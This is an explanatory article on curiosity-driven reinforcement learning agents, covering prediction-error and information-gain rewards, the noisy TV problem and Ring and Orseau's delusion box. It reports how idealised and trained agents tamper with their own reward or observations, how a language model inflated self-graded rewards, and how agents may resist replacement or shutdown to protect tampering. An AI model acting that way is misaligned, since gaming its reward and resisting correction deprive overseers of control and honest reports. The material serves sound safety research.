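# Delusion boxes and self-generated surprise in curiosity-driven agents

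## What curious agents are rewarded for and how they could fake it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. It usually measures success at a task the designer cares about, such as winning a game or carrying a box to a shelf. A curiosity-driven agent gets at least part of its reward for encountering things it failed to predict, or for getting better at predicting them.

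An agent's actions also affect what it observes, so it may be able to cheat. An agent rewarded for surprise might keep watching a screen of random images, alter its own sensor readings if it has access to them, or build a machine just to produce unpredictable output. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used proofs about idealised agents, thought experiments and simulations to study which curiosity rewards lead to such behaviour.

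### Action, observation, reward

At every step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and, ordinarily, a reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, treat this exchange as a turn-based game between two players and call the record of all moves so far the history. The observation may reveal very little. In their small grid-world experiments, it is four bits, one for each neighbouring square, with a 1 for a wall. The agent has to use this limited information to choose actions that maximise the expected value of rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

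An agent that learns only from outside reward does badly when that reward is rare. In a building of six rooms with a single prize in the last one, an agent wandering at random will hardly ever reach the prize, and until it does, every action looks equally worthless. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own predictions or beliefs. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, write the total reward as r = βrⁱ + rᵉ, where rᵉ is the outside reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight given to curiosity. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, trace the word "intrinsic" to psychology, where it describes doing something for its own satisfaction rather than for a separate consequence. They add that researchers often use such rewards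 when the environment supplies no reward at all.

The case for curiosity assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve the tasks that others set it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who designed some of the first curious agents, states this assumption in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). He leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

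### Prediction error, and what Schmidhuber found wrong with it

The simplest intrinsic reward is the prediction-error reward:

r = ‖oₜ₊₁ − ôₜ₊₁‖²

Here oₜ₊₁ is the next observation and ôₜ₊₁ is the agent's prediction of it, so the agent's reward increases with its prediction error.

Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first version to 1990. He expected the reward to fade on its own. The forecasts come from a world model, a network that learns from its errors. As the model improves in one part of the world, its errors there shrink, the reward fades, and the agent moves on to a part it cannot yet predict. Schmidhuber described this process in terms of curiosity and boredom.

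By the following year, Schmidhuber had found a flaw in rewarding an agent for its model's errors. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) pointed out that in a world with randomness some errors never shrink. The agent will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", because it keeps getting rewarded there even though its model can't improve. Later writers named this the noisy TV problem, after a television screen full of static. Schmidhuber saw a related difficulty with things that follow a rule so complicated that the model will take very long to learn it. The agent can keep getting rewarded for these for a long time while it neglects things that are easier to learn. In both cases the reward measures how bad the model is, when it should measure whether the model can get better.

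His remedy was to reward learning progress. A second module estimates how large the world model's error will be in the present situation, once before and once after the latest round of learning, and the reward is the difference:

r = Ê(before) − Ê(after)

The agent's reward is the amount by which its expected error has fallen. Static on a screen therefore gives no reward in the long run, because watching it does not lower the error.

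Schmidhuber tested the learning-progress reward on an agent in a world of 100 states, where the environment reacted randomly in some cases and predictably in others. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. This supported learning progress as a reward, but the experiment didn't include an agent rewarded for raw prediction error, so the claim that noise attracts such an agent had been argued but not yet measured.

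Schmidhuber later recast learning progress in terms of data compression. Let h be everything the agent has observed, and let C(h) be the number of bits that its current compression program needs to store h. The compression-progress reward is

r = C_old(h) − C_new(h)

or, in words, the number of bits the agent saves when it finds a shorter description of what it has already observed. Both lengths refer to the same history, so the mere arrival of new data earns nothing. Newton's law of gravity is the stock example in *Driven by Compression Progress*: a short formula that lets an observer store a great many sightings of falling apples in far less space. By this measure a dark room is boring, because its description is already as short as it can be, and a screen of white noise is just as boring, because its description will never get shorter. Whether an agent could manufacture compression progress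 for itself became a matter of debate.

### Surprise, information and counting

Two further rewards suppose an agent with explicit beliefs. It considers several hypotheses about its world and gives each a weight w, the probability that this hypothesis is the true one. Each hypothesis in turn assigns a probability to the next observation o. Averaging over the hypotheses by weight gives P(o), the agent's overall probability for o, and the entropy-type reward is

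r = −log₂ P(o)

The agent receives more reward for observations it considered less probable, with one extra bit each time the probability halves. An ideal agent that maximises this reward is called an entropy-seeking agent. Aslanides and colleagues also describe a variant that uses −P(o), without the logarithm, and likewise favours improbable observations.

Information gain ignores how improbable the observation was and looks at what it did to the weights. If w is the weight of a hypothesis before the observation and w′ its weight afterwards, then

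r = Σ w′ log₂(w′ / w)

with the sum running over all hypotheses. The agent earns the amount by which an observation moved its beliefs. This is the definition that Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) use in *Planning to Be Surprised*. Aslanides and colleagues instead take the drop in the entropy of the weights, that is, in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The two formulas can disagree about a single observation, but they have the same average before the observation arrives. An ideal agent that maximises information gain is an information-seeking agent.

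Visit-count novelty needs neither forecasts nor hypotheses. The agent keeps a tally N(s) of how often it has been in each state s, and in the simplest version it receives

r = 1 / N(s)

so that every return to the same place is worth less than the last. As Mavor-Parker and colleagues note, tallies become useless where there are too many distinct states to count. Designers then estimate a "pseudo-count" from a statistical model of which states are common.

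### A screen and a coin

Suppose a screen shows one of 256 images at each look, all equally likely, and an agent knows this. Each image has probability 1/256, so every look, even the thousandth, brings −log₂(1/256) = 8 bits of surprise. Information gain is always zero, because no image is evidence for or against any hypothesis the agent still holds.

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and at first it thinks both equally likely. Its overall probability of heads is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the first toss carries 1 bit of surprise. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 90% hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. The agent's uncertainty about the bias falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it has learned 0.53 bits. It would have learned just as much from tails, which would favor the 10% hypothesis instead. After many tosses the agent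 knows the bias, so it learns nothing from further tosses, even though each one still surprises it by 0.47 bits on average.

| | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | Surprise that learning cannot remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, every look | 8 bits | 0 bits | 8 bits |
| Coin, first toss | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Coin, bias known | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

The middle column is reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which more experience removes. The last column is irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which comes from the screen or the coin rather than from the agent's ignorance. Surprise is the sum of the two. More generally, Sun and colleagues prove that the expected information gain of an action equals the mutual information between the unknown truth and the next observation. This is the expected surprise minus the surprise that would remain if the agent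 already knew the truth.

The gap grows over time. An entropy-seeking agent gets 8,000 bits of reward from a thousand looks at the screen. An information-seeking agent gets no more than 1 bit on average from the coin over its whole life, because it starts with only 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin's bias. Sun and colleagues calculate that even if the bias could be any number between 0 and 1, the expected total would grow only with the logarithm of the number of tosses.

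The entropy-type reward can still be sensible in a world where nothing happens by chance. Each hypothesis then predicts exactly what will come next, so the agent can be surprised only if it is unsure which hypothesis is true. Aslanides and colleagues observe that an entropy-seeking agent in such a world behaves like a knowledge-seeking one. This equivalence fails when outcomes depend on chance. Practical agents face a further difficulty. Mavor-Parker and colleagues split the average squared prediction error into noise, bias (the model's systematic error) and variance (the error that comes from having learned from limited data). A curious agent should go where the variance is large, but in practice it can observe only the sum, which may be large because of noise alone.

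Whether a bonus based on visit counts fades depends on how many images the screen can show. If the agent treats each image as a separate state and there are only 256, the bonus fades once it has seen them all many times. But a black-and-white screen of 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible images, so practically every look would be a first visit and the bonus would never fade.

Under one version of information gain, an agent can collect reward without ending up knowing more. Suppose the coin lands heads and then tails, so that the weights go from 50:50 to 90:10 and back to 50:50. The entropy version of the reward gives 0.53 bits for the first toss and −0.53 bits for the second. The version in *Planning to Be Surprised* gives 0.53 bits and then another 0.74, because both tosses changed the agent's beliefs. Sun and colleagues ran a similar case with 1,000 random samples and found that the sum of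 the individual gains climbed steadily while the knowledge gained since the start went up and down. The two are equal only in expectation. An agent that plans ahead with correct probabilities is therefore not misled, but a high total reward doesn't prove that it has learned much.

### Wireheading

Wireheading is the standard word for obtaining reward by controlling the signal that carries it, without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The term goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The rats kept pressing and even forgot to eat and sleep, according to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* explains why a machine might do the same.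 If a designer sends a large reward to indicate that the world is in a good state, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself the good thing, and no observation can refute that.

The term "wireheading" is used in different ways. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function (the program that turns information about the world into a number) from tampering with the inputs to that program, and they note that other authors call the first wireheading. The online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the word more narrowly, for direct interference with the number on its way to the learning algorithm. These distinctions are hard to maintain for a curious agent because it computes its reward from its observations, so whoever controls the observations controls much of the reward.

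Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that manipulation beats honest work under certain conditions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one action always produces an observation worth 1 regardless of the state of the world, and honest actions earn at most q on average, where q is less than 1. The manipulating action then beats every honest action by at least 1 − q, however much the agent values the future. Trained systems also behave this way. When Africa and Ting used a language model's grades for its own summaries as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents with an action for tampering with their reward solved a task with a key and a locked door in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action.

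Those agents were not curious, and the proof does not carry over to curious ones as it stands, because it needs an observation that always gives the maximum reward. A curious agent's reward for an observation depends on what its model has already learned, so a fake that gave a high reward yesterday may give none today. An agent rewarded for prediction error soon gets nothing from a constant picture, but it keeps getting reward from a stream of random pictures. An agent rewarded for information gain gets nothing from that stream if it already knows the pictures are random. Working out which agents would cheat therefore requires a separate analysis for each type of reward and each form of cheating, since those forms can be quite different.

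### Altering, triggering, building

The best-known model of an agent that alters its own observations is the delusion box, from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011). The box sits between the world and the agent and runs whatever program the agent gives it, so the agent controls what it observes. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) expresses the same idea as r = d(ř), where r is the reward the agent receives, ř is the true reward, and d is a function that the agent's own action has put in place, such as one that always returns 1. If reward arrives on its own channel, the agent can fake that channel and still observe everything else. But a reward for surprise or correct prediction has no separate channel, so to fake it the agent must replace the observations themselves, and it stops seeing the world to the extent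 that it does so.

An agent given a remote control for an existing noisy screen can choose when a new image appears but not which one. Researchers call this action-triggered noise. The agent loses time, but its sensors still work, it can still see the rest of the room, and it can walk away whenever something else offers more reward. Under Africa and Ting's definitions, this is ordinary reward hacking rather than wireheading, because the reward function correctly measures surprise and the designer's mistake was using surprise as a proxy for learning. A designer can try to defeat noise by having the agent ignore whatever it cannot influence, which works for a screen that flickers by itself but fails once the agent holds the remote.

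An agent that builds a new source of data controls the mechanism but may not control the individual outputs, as with a machine that throws dice. It may also fail to predict them even when it knows the rule. If the agent wrote a short program that prints the digits of π, a simple statistical predictor would still register about 3.3 bits of surprise per digit. Building a source is the hardest act to condemn, because the agent can still observe everything it could before and the machine is a real part of the world. *Driven by Compression Progress* defines curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" regular data of a new kind, and counts composers and painters among the curious. A physicist who builds an accelerator also produces events that would not otherwise have occurred. The objectionable case is self-generated surprise, which the agent causes by its own actions and which teaches it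 nothing further about the world. The dice machine is clearly an example. A puzzle box whose rules its builder has yet to work out is less clear, because the agent can learn something from it, but only about the box.

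## The delusion box argument: which agents would alter their own observations

At a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, Ring and Orseau asked what an extremely capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own observations. They compared four agents that learn and plan in the same way and differ only in what they value. They argued that all but the agent that values knowledge would deceive themselves.

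### AIXI and its relatives

All four agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program. It starts by giving every possible program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. It drops the programs that fail to reproduce the observations so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, other agents may do better in a particular environment, but none can expect more reward on average across environments weighted this way.

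No computer could run AIXI. Ring and Orseau accept this because only an incomputable agent is sure to find the best strategy. If such an agent deceives itself, the cause must be what it values rather than poor planning.

They generalise AIXI by allowing any prior weights ρ and any utility function u, which assigns a number to the whole history h of actions and observations. The value of taking action a after history h is

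v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

with the sum running over every possible next observation o. The value of a history is

v(h) = w · u(h) + max v(ha)

where w is the weight that the agent puts on that moment and the maximum is over all possible next actions. The two formulas refer to each other, so together they work through every possible future, and the agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

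Every candidate program is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same observations when given the same actions. The agent may still not know which program it is dealing with.

The four agents differ in u and w:

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, but each counts half as much as the one before |
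| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead |

AIXI is a reward-seeking agent. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and it judges success by its observations alone. A designer who wants a finished tower must therefore specify something like a camera picture of one. The prediction-seeking agent always predicts the observation it considers most probable, and it tries to be right as often as possible.

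The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on ρ(h). Because the candidate programs are deterministic, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of those that fit the history. Each informative observation eliminates some of them, so ρ(h) falls as the agent learns. If 1/8 of the weight remains, the agent has gained −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of information since the start. In later terminology, this agent is entropy-seeking, which in a deterministic world also makes it knowledge-seeking.

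### How the box works

Ring and Orseau call the part of the world behind the delusion box the inner environment. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, so the agent can keep acting in the world while it falsifies its observations. At first d leaves the agent's observations unchanged, and the inner environment cannot read d.

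The box stands for any way a real agent might interfere with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to discover this. They also assume that P(DB), the agent's estimated probability that the environment contains a delusion box, is as high as the argument requires.

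### Reward and goals

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. It can write a program that replaces every reward with 1, the maximum. Let r̄ be the average reward per step that it expects without the box. If it uses the box, its expected reward per step is at least P(DB) × 1, even if it gets nothing when the box turns out not to exist. If it does not use the box, its expected reward is at most

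P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

which generously assumes perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is better when P(DB) exceeds this amount. Collecting the terms in P(DB) gives P(DB) × (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists (1/1.5 = 0.67). An agent that expects 0.9 has less to gain, so it needs to be more than 91% sure (1/1.1 = 0.91).

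These figures are upper limits, and the agent might well start earlier. If a box program has no effect in a world without a box, the agent could send the program while carrying on with its honest work. It would lose nothing by trying, so even a small probability of a box would be enough.

Statement 2 makes the same claim about the goal-seeking agent, for which the advantage of the box is speed. Let n be the length of the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal, and let l be the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. With the box it can produce the n observations directly. Since the value of success halves with each step of delay, using the box is worth at least P(DB) × 2^−n and honest work is worth at most 2^−l. The agent therefore uses the box when

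P(DB) > 2^(n−l)

Suppose a single picture of a finished tower satisfies the goal and building the tower takes ten actions. With n = 1 and l = 10, the threshold is 2^−9, or about 0.2%. The threshold rises to 50% if building takes only one step longer than using the box, and to 100% if both take the same time, in which case the argument gives the agent no reason to use the box.

The threshold for the tower is very low because the agent is extremely impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by 1% instead of half, the threshold would be 0.99⁹, or 91%. The agent would still choose the box if it were certain that the box existed, but not if the box were only a remote possibility.

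### Why the prediction-seeker blinds itself

A prediction-seeking agent predicts correctly more often when its observations are simple. If it sets the box to show the same picture at every step, it will never predict wrongly again. According to Statement 3, the agent will do this as soon as it believes the box exists, which will usually happen long before it understands the world.

The argument is based on counting the agent's wrong predictions. Suppose there are only two possible observations at each step. The agent predicts the one backed by more than half the weight of the surviving programs, so each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. A program with prior weight ρ(q) therefore becomes dominant after at most about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes. If the true environment has a weight of 2^−100, the agent may need about 100 mistakes to identify it. But many possible environments contain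 a delusion box, and their combined weight must be greater than that of any one of them. If their combined weight is 1/8, about three mistakes may be enough to convince the agent that there is a box, which it can then use to cut itself off from the environment and avoid the other 97 mistakes.

In a deterministic world this temptation is temporary. An agent that had already made its 100 mistakes would know the true program and predict the inner environment perfectly, so it would gain nothing more from the box. The argument works best for an agent with a great deal left to learn, as any agent in a complicated world would have.

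Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, but one that can still reason and take in information, because it needs to falsify only its reward. The prediction-seeking agent has to replace the whole observation, and the goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations its goal refers to.

### Why the knowledge-seeker gains little from the box

The knowledge-seeking agent acts to eliminate as many possible environments as it can. If it programs the box to show a blank picture and then sees one, it learns that the box works. It learns nothing from seeing the blank picture again, because every environment with a working box would produce the same observation. In the paper's notation, a box program cannot reduce ρ(h) below the combined weight of all the environments that contain a box, but observing the inner environment can reduce it towards the weight of the true environment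 alone.

Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in three hidden bits and in whether they contain a delusion box. The agent can check each bit with one look. If its world has a box and it uses the box at every step, it eliminates only the eight worlds without one. ρ(h) then stays at 1/2 however long the agent continues, and it gains 1 bit of information. If it instead looks three times and tests the box once, it eliminates every world but the true one, so ρ(h) falls to 1/16 and it gains 4 bits.

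The example also shows why Statement 4 rules out only the agent "consistently" using the box. Testing the box once is worthwhile because the agent learns whether it exists, which is a fact about the world.

Some uses of the box would also do no harm. If the program swapped black and white in every picture, the agent could reverse the change and learn as much as before. Ring and Orseau's argument assumes that using the box hides the inner environment, which is true of a program that shows a blank picture but not of every program. But the agent could not learn more this way. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* notes that altering a signal can never make it more informative.

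### Gaps in the argument

Ring and Orseau (2011) call their results "statements" and the reasoning behind them "arguments", and they give proofs only where they can. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the arguments about the three self-deceiving agents look formal but are not complete proofs.

For the reward-seeking agent, later work has largely filled this gap. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if an agent can take an action that rewires its reward, and the rewired reward is higher than any genuine one, its best policy is to rewire whenever possible, whatever else it believes about the world. This is close to Africa and Ting's result on actions that always produce the maximum reward.

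These results do not guarantee that an agent will discover the box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough, but an ideal agent may never explore enough. AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to increase its reward, and *From AGI to ASI* notes that it stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter. An agent with this prior strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. It may therefore never depart from that policy or learn that the belief is false, and it would leave the box alone if the policy did not involve it.

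The dogmatic prior also weakens Ring and Orseau's expectation that each learning agent will end up behaving like an optimal version of itself that knows the true environment from the start. This is not true of AIXI in general, although *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds that better exploration methods can reduce the problem.

Statement 4 depends on this expectation the most. It concerns only the optimal version of the agent, which knows which environment it is in but still measures its knowledge as if it did not. The paper argues that this agent will not use the box consistently, then supposes that the learning agent will behave similarly. But the paper's discussion section presents the learning agent as the one that avoids constant use of the box.

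Even the optimal version of the knowledge-seeking agent cares only about how much it will know m steps from now, and that point moves forward with every step. In the world with three hidden bits, four steps are enough to learn everything, so if m is 10, the agent loses nothing by using the box now and looking later. The same is true at the next step, so it could put off looking forever. In a world with always more to learn, each wasted step would leave it knowing less.

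The argument also requires the agent to know what its own program will produce. An ideal agent always does, because the paper's box programs are deterministic, like its environments, and the agent has unlimited computing power. It could work out any number of digits of π in advance, for example. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the knowledge-seeking agent's resistance depends on the box being unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability.

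Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, argue that agents should come closer to ideal reasoning as they become more intelligent. They also warn against reading too much into results about ideal agents, because practical agents rarely update their beliefs perfectly. Experiments are needed to determine what trained reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do when they can falsify their observations.

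### Agents that the environment can rewrite

So far the four agents have risked nothing by using the box, because nothing in the world can harm them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". AIXI believes that it acts on the world from outside and that nothing that happens in the world can overwrite its policy.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read, change or delete it. The agent can also change its code, since each of its actions now includes a proposed next version of itself. The environment then returns an observation and the code that will actually run at the next step. An imaginary computer of unlimited speed, outside the environment, runs this code. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) later removed this outside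 computer, so that the environment itself computes the agent and limits its time and memory.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent has a utility of 1 while its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. It explores only as far as knowledge helps it avoid danger, and Statement 5 is that in some environments it will stop exploring altogether. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes action 0, and does nothing when it takes action 1. Once the agent considers this rule probable enough, it will never take action 0 again, so it would never find out if action 0 later became harmless.

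Statement 6, the paper's best-known claim about mortality, is that in a special case an optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. In this case the environment can replace the agent's code only with a "simpleton", a program that takes the same action at every step and sets the box to produce a reward of 0. The optimal agent makes the box produce a reward of 1 at every step while its own code is running, and the reward is 0 forever once the simpleton takes over. Its reward therefore matches the survival agent's utility function. Since both agents also plan over the same number of steps, they choose the same actions.

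Such an agent no longer has an incentive to do its task, and it needs to know about the world only to protect itself. The setup lets information about the inner environment through while the box falsifies the reward, so the agent can watch for threats as it collects the false reward.

The equivalence between the reward-seeking agent and the survival agent depends on the details of the special case, in which the simpleton sets the reward to the lowest possible value. If the simpleton left the box producing a reward of 1, the reward-seeking agent would have no reason to resist being replaced, but the survival agent would still resist. And if someone could disconnect the box without touching the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent would try to protect the box, but the survival agent would have no reason to. Ring and Orseau prove the equivalence only for the optimal agent and say it is reasonable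 to assume that a learning agent will come to act the same way.

The size of the rewards also matters. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They found that merely rescaling the rewards can radically change the agent's behaviour. If death amounts to a reward of 0, an agent has reason to stay alive when its rewards are all positive but not when they are all negative.

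*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a more general version of the survival claim. It argues that an agent which maximises all its future reward, and expects to be able to tamper with that reward, has reason to stop people from switching it off or ending the tampering. On this view, the possibility of tampering later is enough to give the agent a strong goal of self-preservation.

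The other two self-deceiving agents face a conflict, because using the box hides the dangers they need to see. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal without deceiving itself, unless doing so was dangerous. They describe another special case for the prediction-seeking agent, in which the simpleton switches the box off and lets the real, hard-to-predict observations through. The optimal version then tries to survive, much as the reward-seeking agent does. A learning version has a harder choice, because it must observe the world to live longer, and each observation risks a wrong prediction.

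Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent does not turn into a survival agent. It tries to survive, because it can't choose informative actions once something has replaced its code, but survival alone is not enough for it. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This agent has to stay intact to be surprised, but it can stay intact for a long time without being surprised, so it also has to keep exploring. The argument assumes that the delusion box cannot supply the surprises, and it concerns this simpler agent rather than the knowledge-seeking agent itself.

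Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments support the narrower claim that such an agent would keep observing the world, but not that it would do anything useful or that its experiments would be harmless. Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that such an agent might still take harmful actions to gain knowledge, and that most designers want agents that pursue some other goal.

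### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard proposed a way for agents with other goals to avoid the box. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then bases its utility on the state of the world according to that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are rather than what he sees. A picture of happy dogs would not help them, and it would make it harder for him to notice if something was wrong.

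Formally, let z be a possible history of the model's internal states. The agent's utility is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(h, z)

where P(z | h) is the probability of z given everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over all possible z. In Hibbard's examples the agent's utility depends on guessing part of the state correctly, so it needs P(z | h) to be as close to certainty as possible, and for that it needs accurate observations.

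In one example, a variable is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then the environment picks a new value at random. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the variable's next value. It can also set its own observation to any value, which is a simple delusion box. If it leaves its observation unaltered, it knows the next value at three steps out of four and has a 50% chance of guessing the other, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. If it always falsifies its observation, it loses track of the variable and can average no better than 0.5. An agent whose utility depended on its guess matching the observation instead of the variable would use the box and score 1.

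In the other example, the agent never directly observes the variable it has to guess and must infer it from two others. This agent also does better if it does not alter its observations. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove anything about a broad class of agents, and Everitt and colleagues later made the same criticism.

A more practical weakness of the proposal is that the designer has to say what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph, to match with parts of the model. But the agent may find no match or several, and in a completely unknown environment the designer would have nothing to describe.

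In Hibbard's examples, the agent keeps observing because chance events would otherwise make its beliefs out of date. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything and would have no reason to keep observing. Hibbard doesn't consider this a serious problem for agents in our universe, which he regards as fundamentally random.

The agent also depends on the accuracy of its model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. He argues that an agent with such a poor model would have worse problems than wireheading. His later book adds that the agent should revise its utility function as its model improves, but may try to prevent the revision because it may look like a loss under its current utility function.

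An agent might also rewrite its utility function to enjoy the box. Hibbard proved that it will not, because it judges the change by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can't alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt (2016) showed more precisely, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates its effects and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

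### Everitt and Hutter's self-delusion function

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter express both kinds of agent in the same notation. They divide the world state s into an inner state, such as the position on a chess board, and a self-delusion function d. This function represents the condition of the agent's reward sensor by mapping the true reward to the reward the agent receives.

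A reward-seeking agent maximises the reward it expects to receive, so it fixes its sensor at 1. An agent with a utility function over states instead maximises

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s. If u depends only on the inner state, d drops out of the sum and the agent gains nothing by tampering. This is Everitt and Hutter's formal version of Hibbard's argument, and the proof takes only a few lines.

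The argument can fail because the sensor is part of the state, so a utility function over states may depend on it. If u(s) is defined as whatever reward the sensor would report in state s, the agent's utility is a function of the world, but the agent will still fix its sensor at 1. Besides basing utility on a model, the designer must therefore make sure that the utility function ignores the parts of the model that represent the agent's own sensors. Those parts may be hard to find if the agent learned the model itself.

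Everitt and Hutter's solution lets the agent learn the true utility function from its rewards, but the agent may take an action only if the rewards it expects to receive match those it would expect from its beliefs about that function. For example, a chess agent that does not yet know which positions win might consider rewards of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely. If it made its sensor always report 1, it would be certain to receive a 1, although it believes the true reward has only a one-in-three chance of being 1. The rule forbids the action because these probabilities differ.

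They prove that an agent under this rule has no incentive to tamper, though it might still do so by accident. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the agent's two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is intact. How to guarantee this in general remains an open question.

Here d alters only the reward, and curious agents have no separate reward signal to protect. A designer also cannot simply tell them to value the inner state of the world, because they value their own success at predicting it or learning about it.

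## Ideal curious agents in worlds with randomness: proofs and simulations

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains little from a delusion box because it can predict what its own deterministic program will show. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau made the point more generally, saying that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot put new knowledge into the world, because it already knows whatever it would put there.

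This reasoning fails for a random number generator. An agent that switches one on may know exactly how it works and still not know which number comes next. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds. In a world with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. Orseau thought one could well call this self-delusion. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proposed a successor that measures knowledge differently and does not have this weakness.

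### Three utility functions

If hypothesis i has weight wᵢ and gives the next observation o a probability Pᵢ(o), the agent's overall probability for o is the mixture

P(o) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(o)

with the sum running over all hypotheses. As Aslanides and colleagues point out, the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true enters this formula through the weights, and noise enters through the probabilities Pᵢ(o).

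Three knowledge-seeking agents, or KSAs, differ only in the utility they get from an observation:

| Agent | Utility of observation o |
|---|---|
| Shannon-KSA | −log₂ P(o) |
| Square-KSA | −P(o) |
| KL-KSA | Ent(w) − Ent(w′) |

Here Ent(w) = −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ is the entropy of the weights before the observation, and Ent(w′) is their entropy afterwards. Entropy is highest when all the hypotheses are equally likely and falls to zero when the agent is certain of one.

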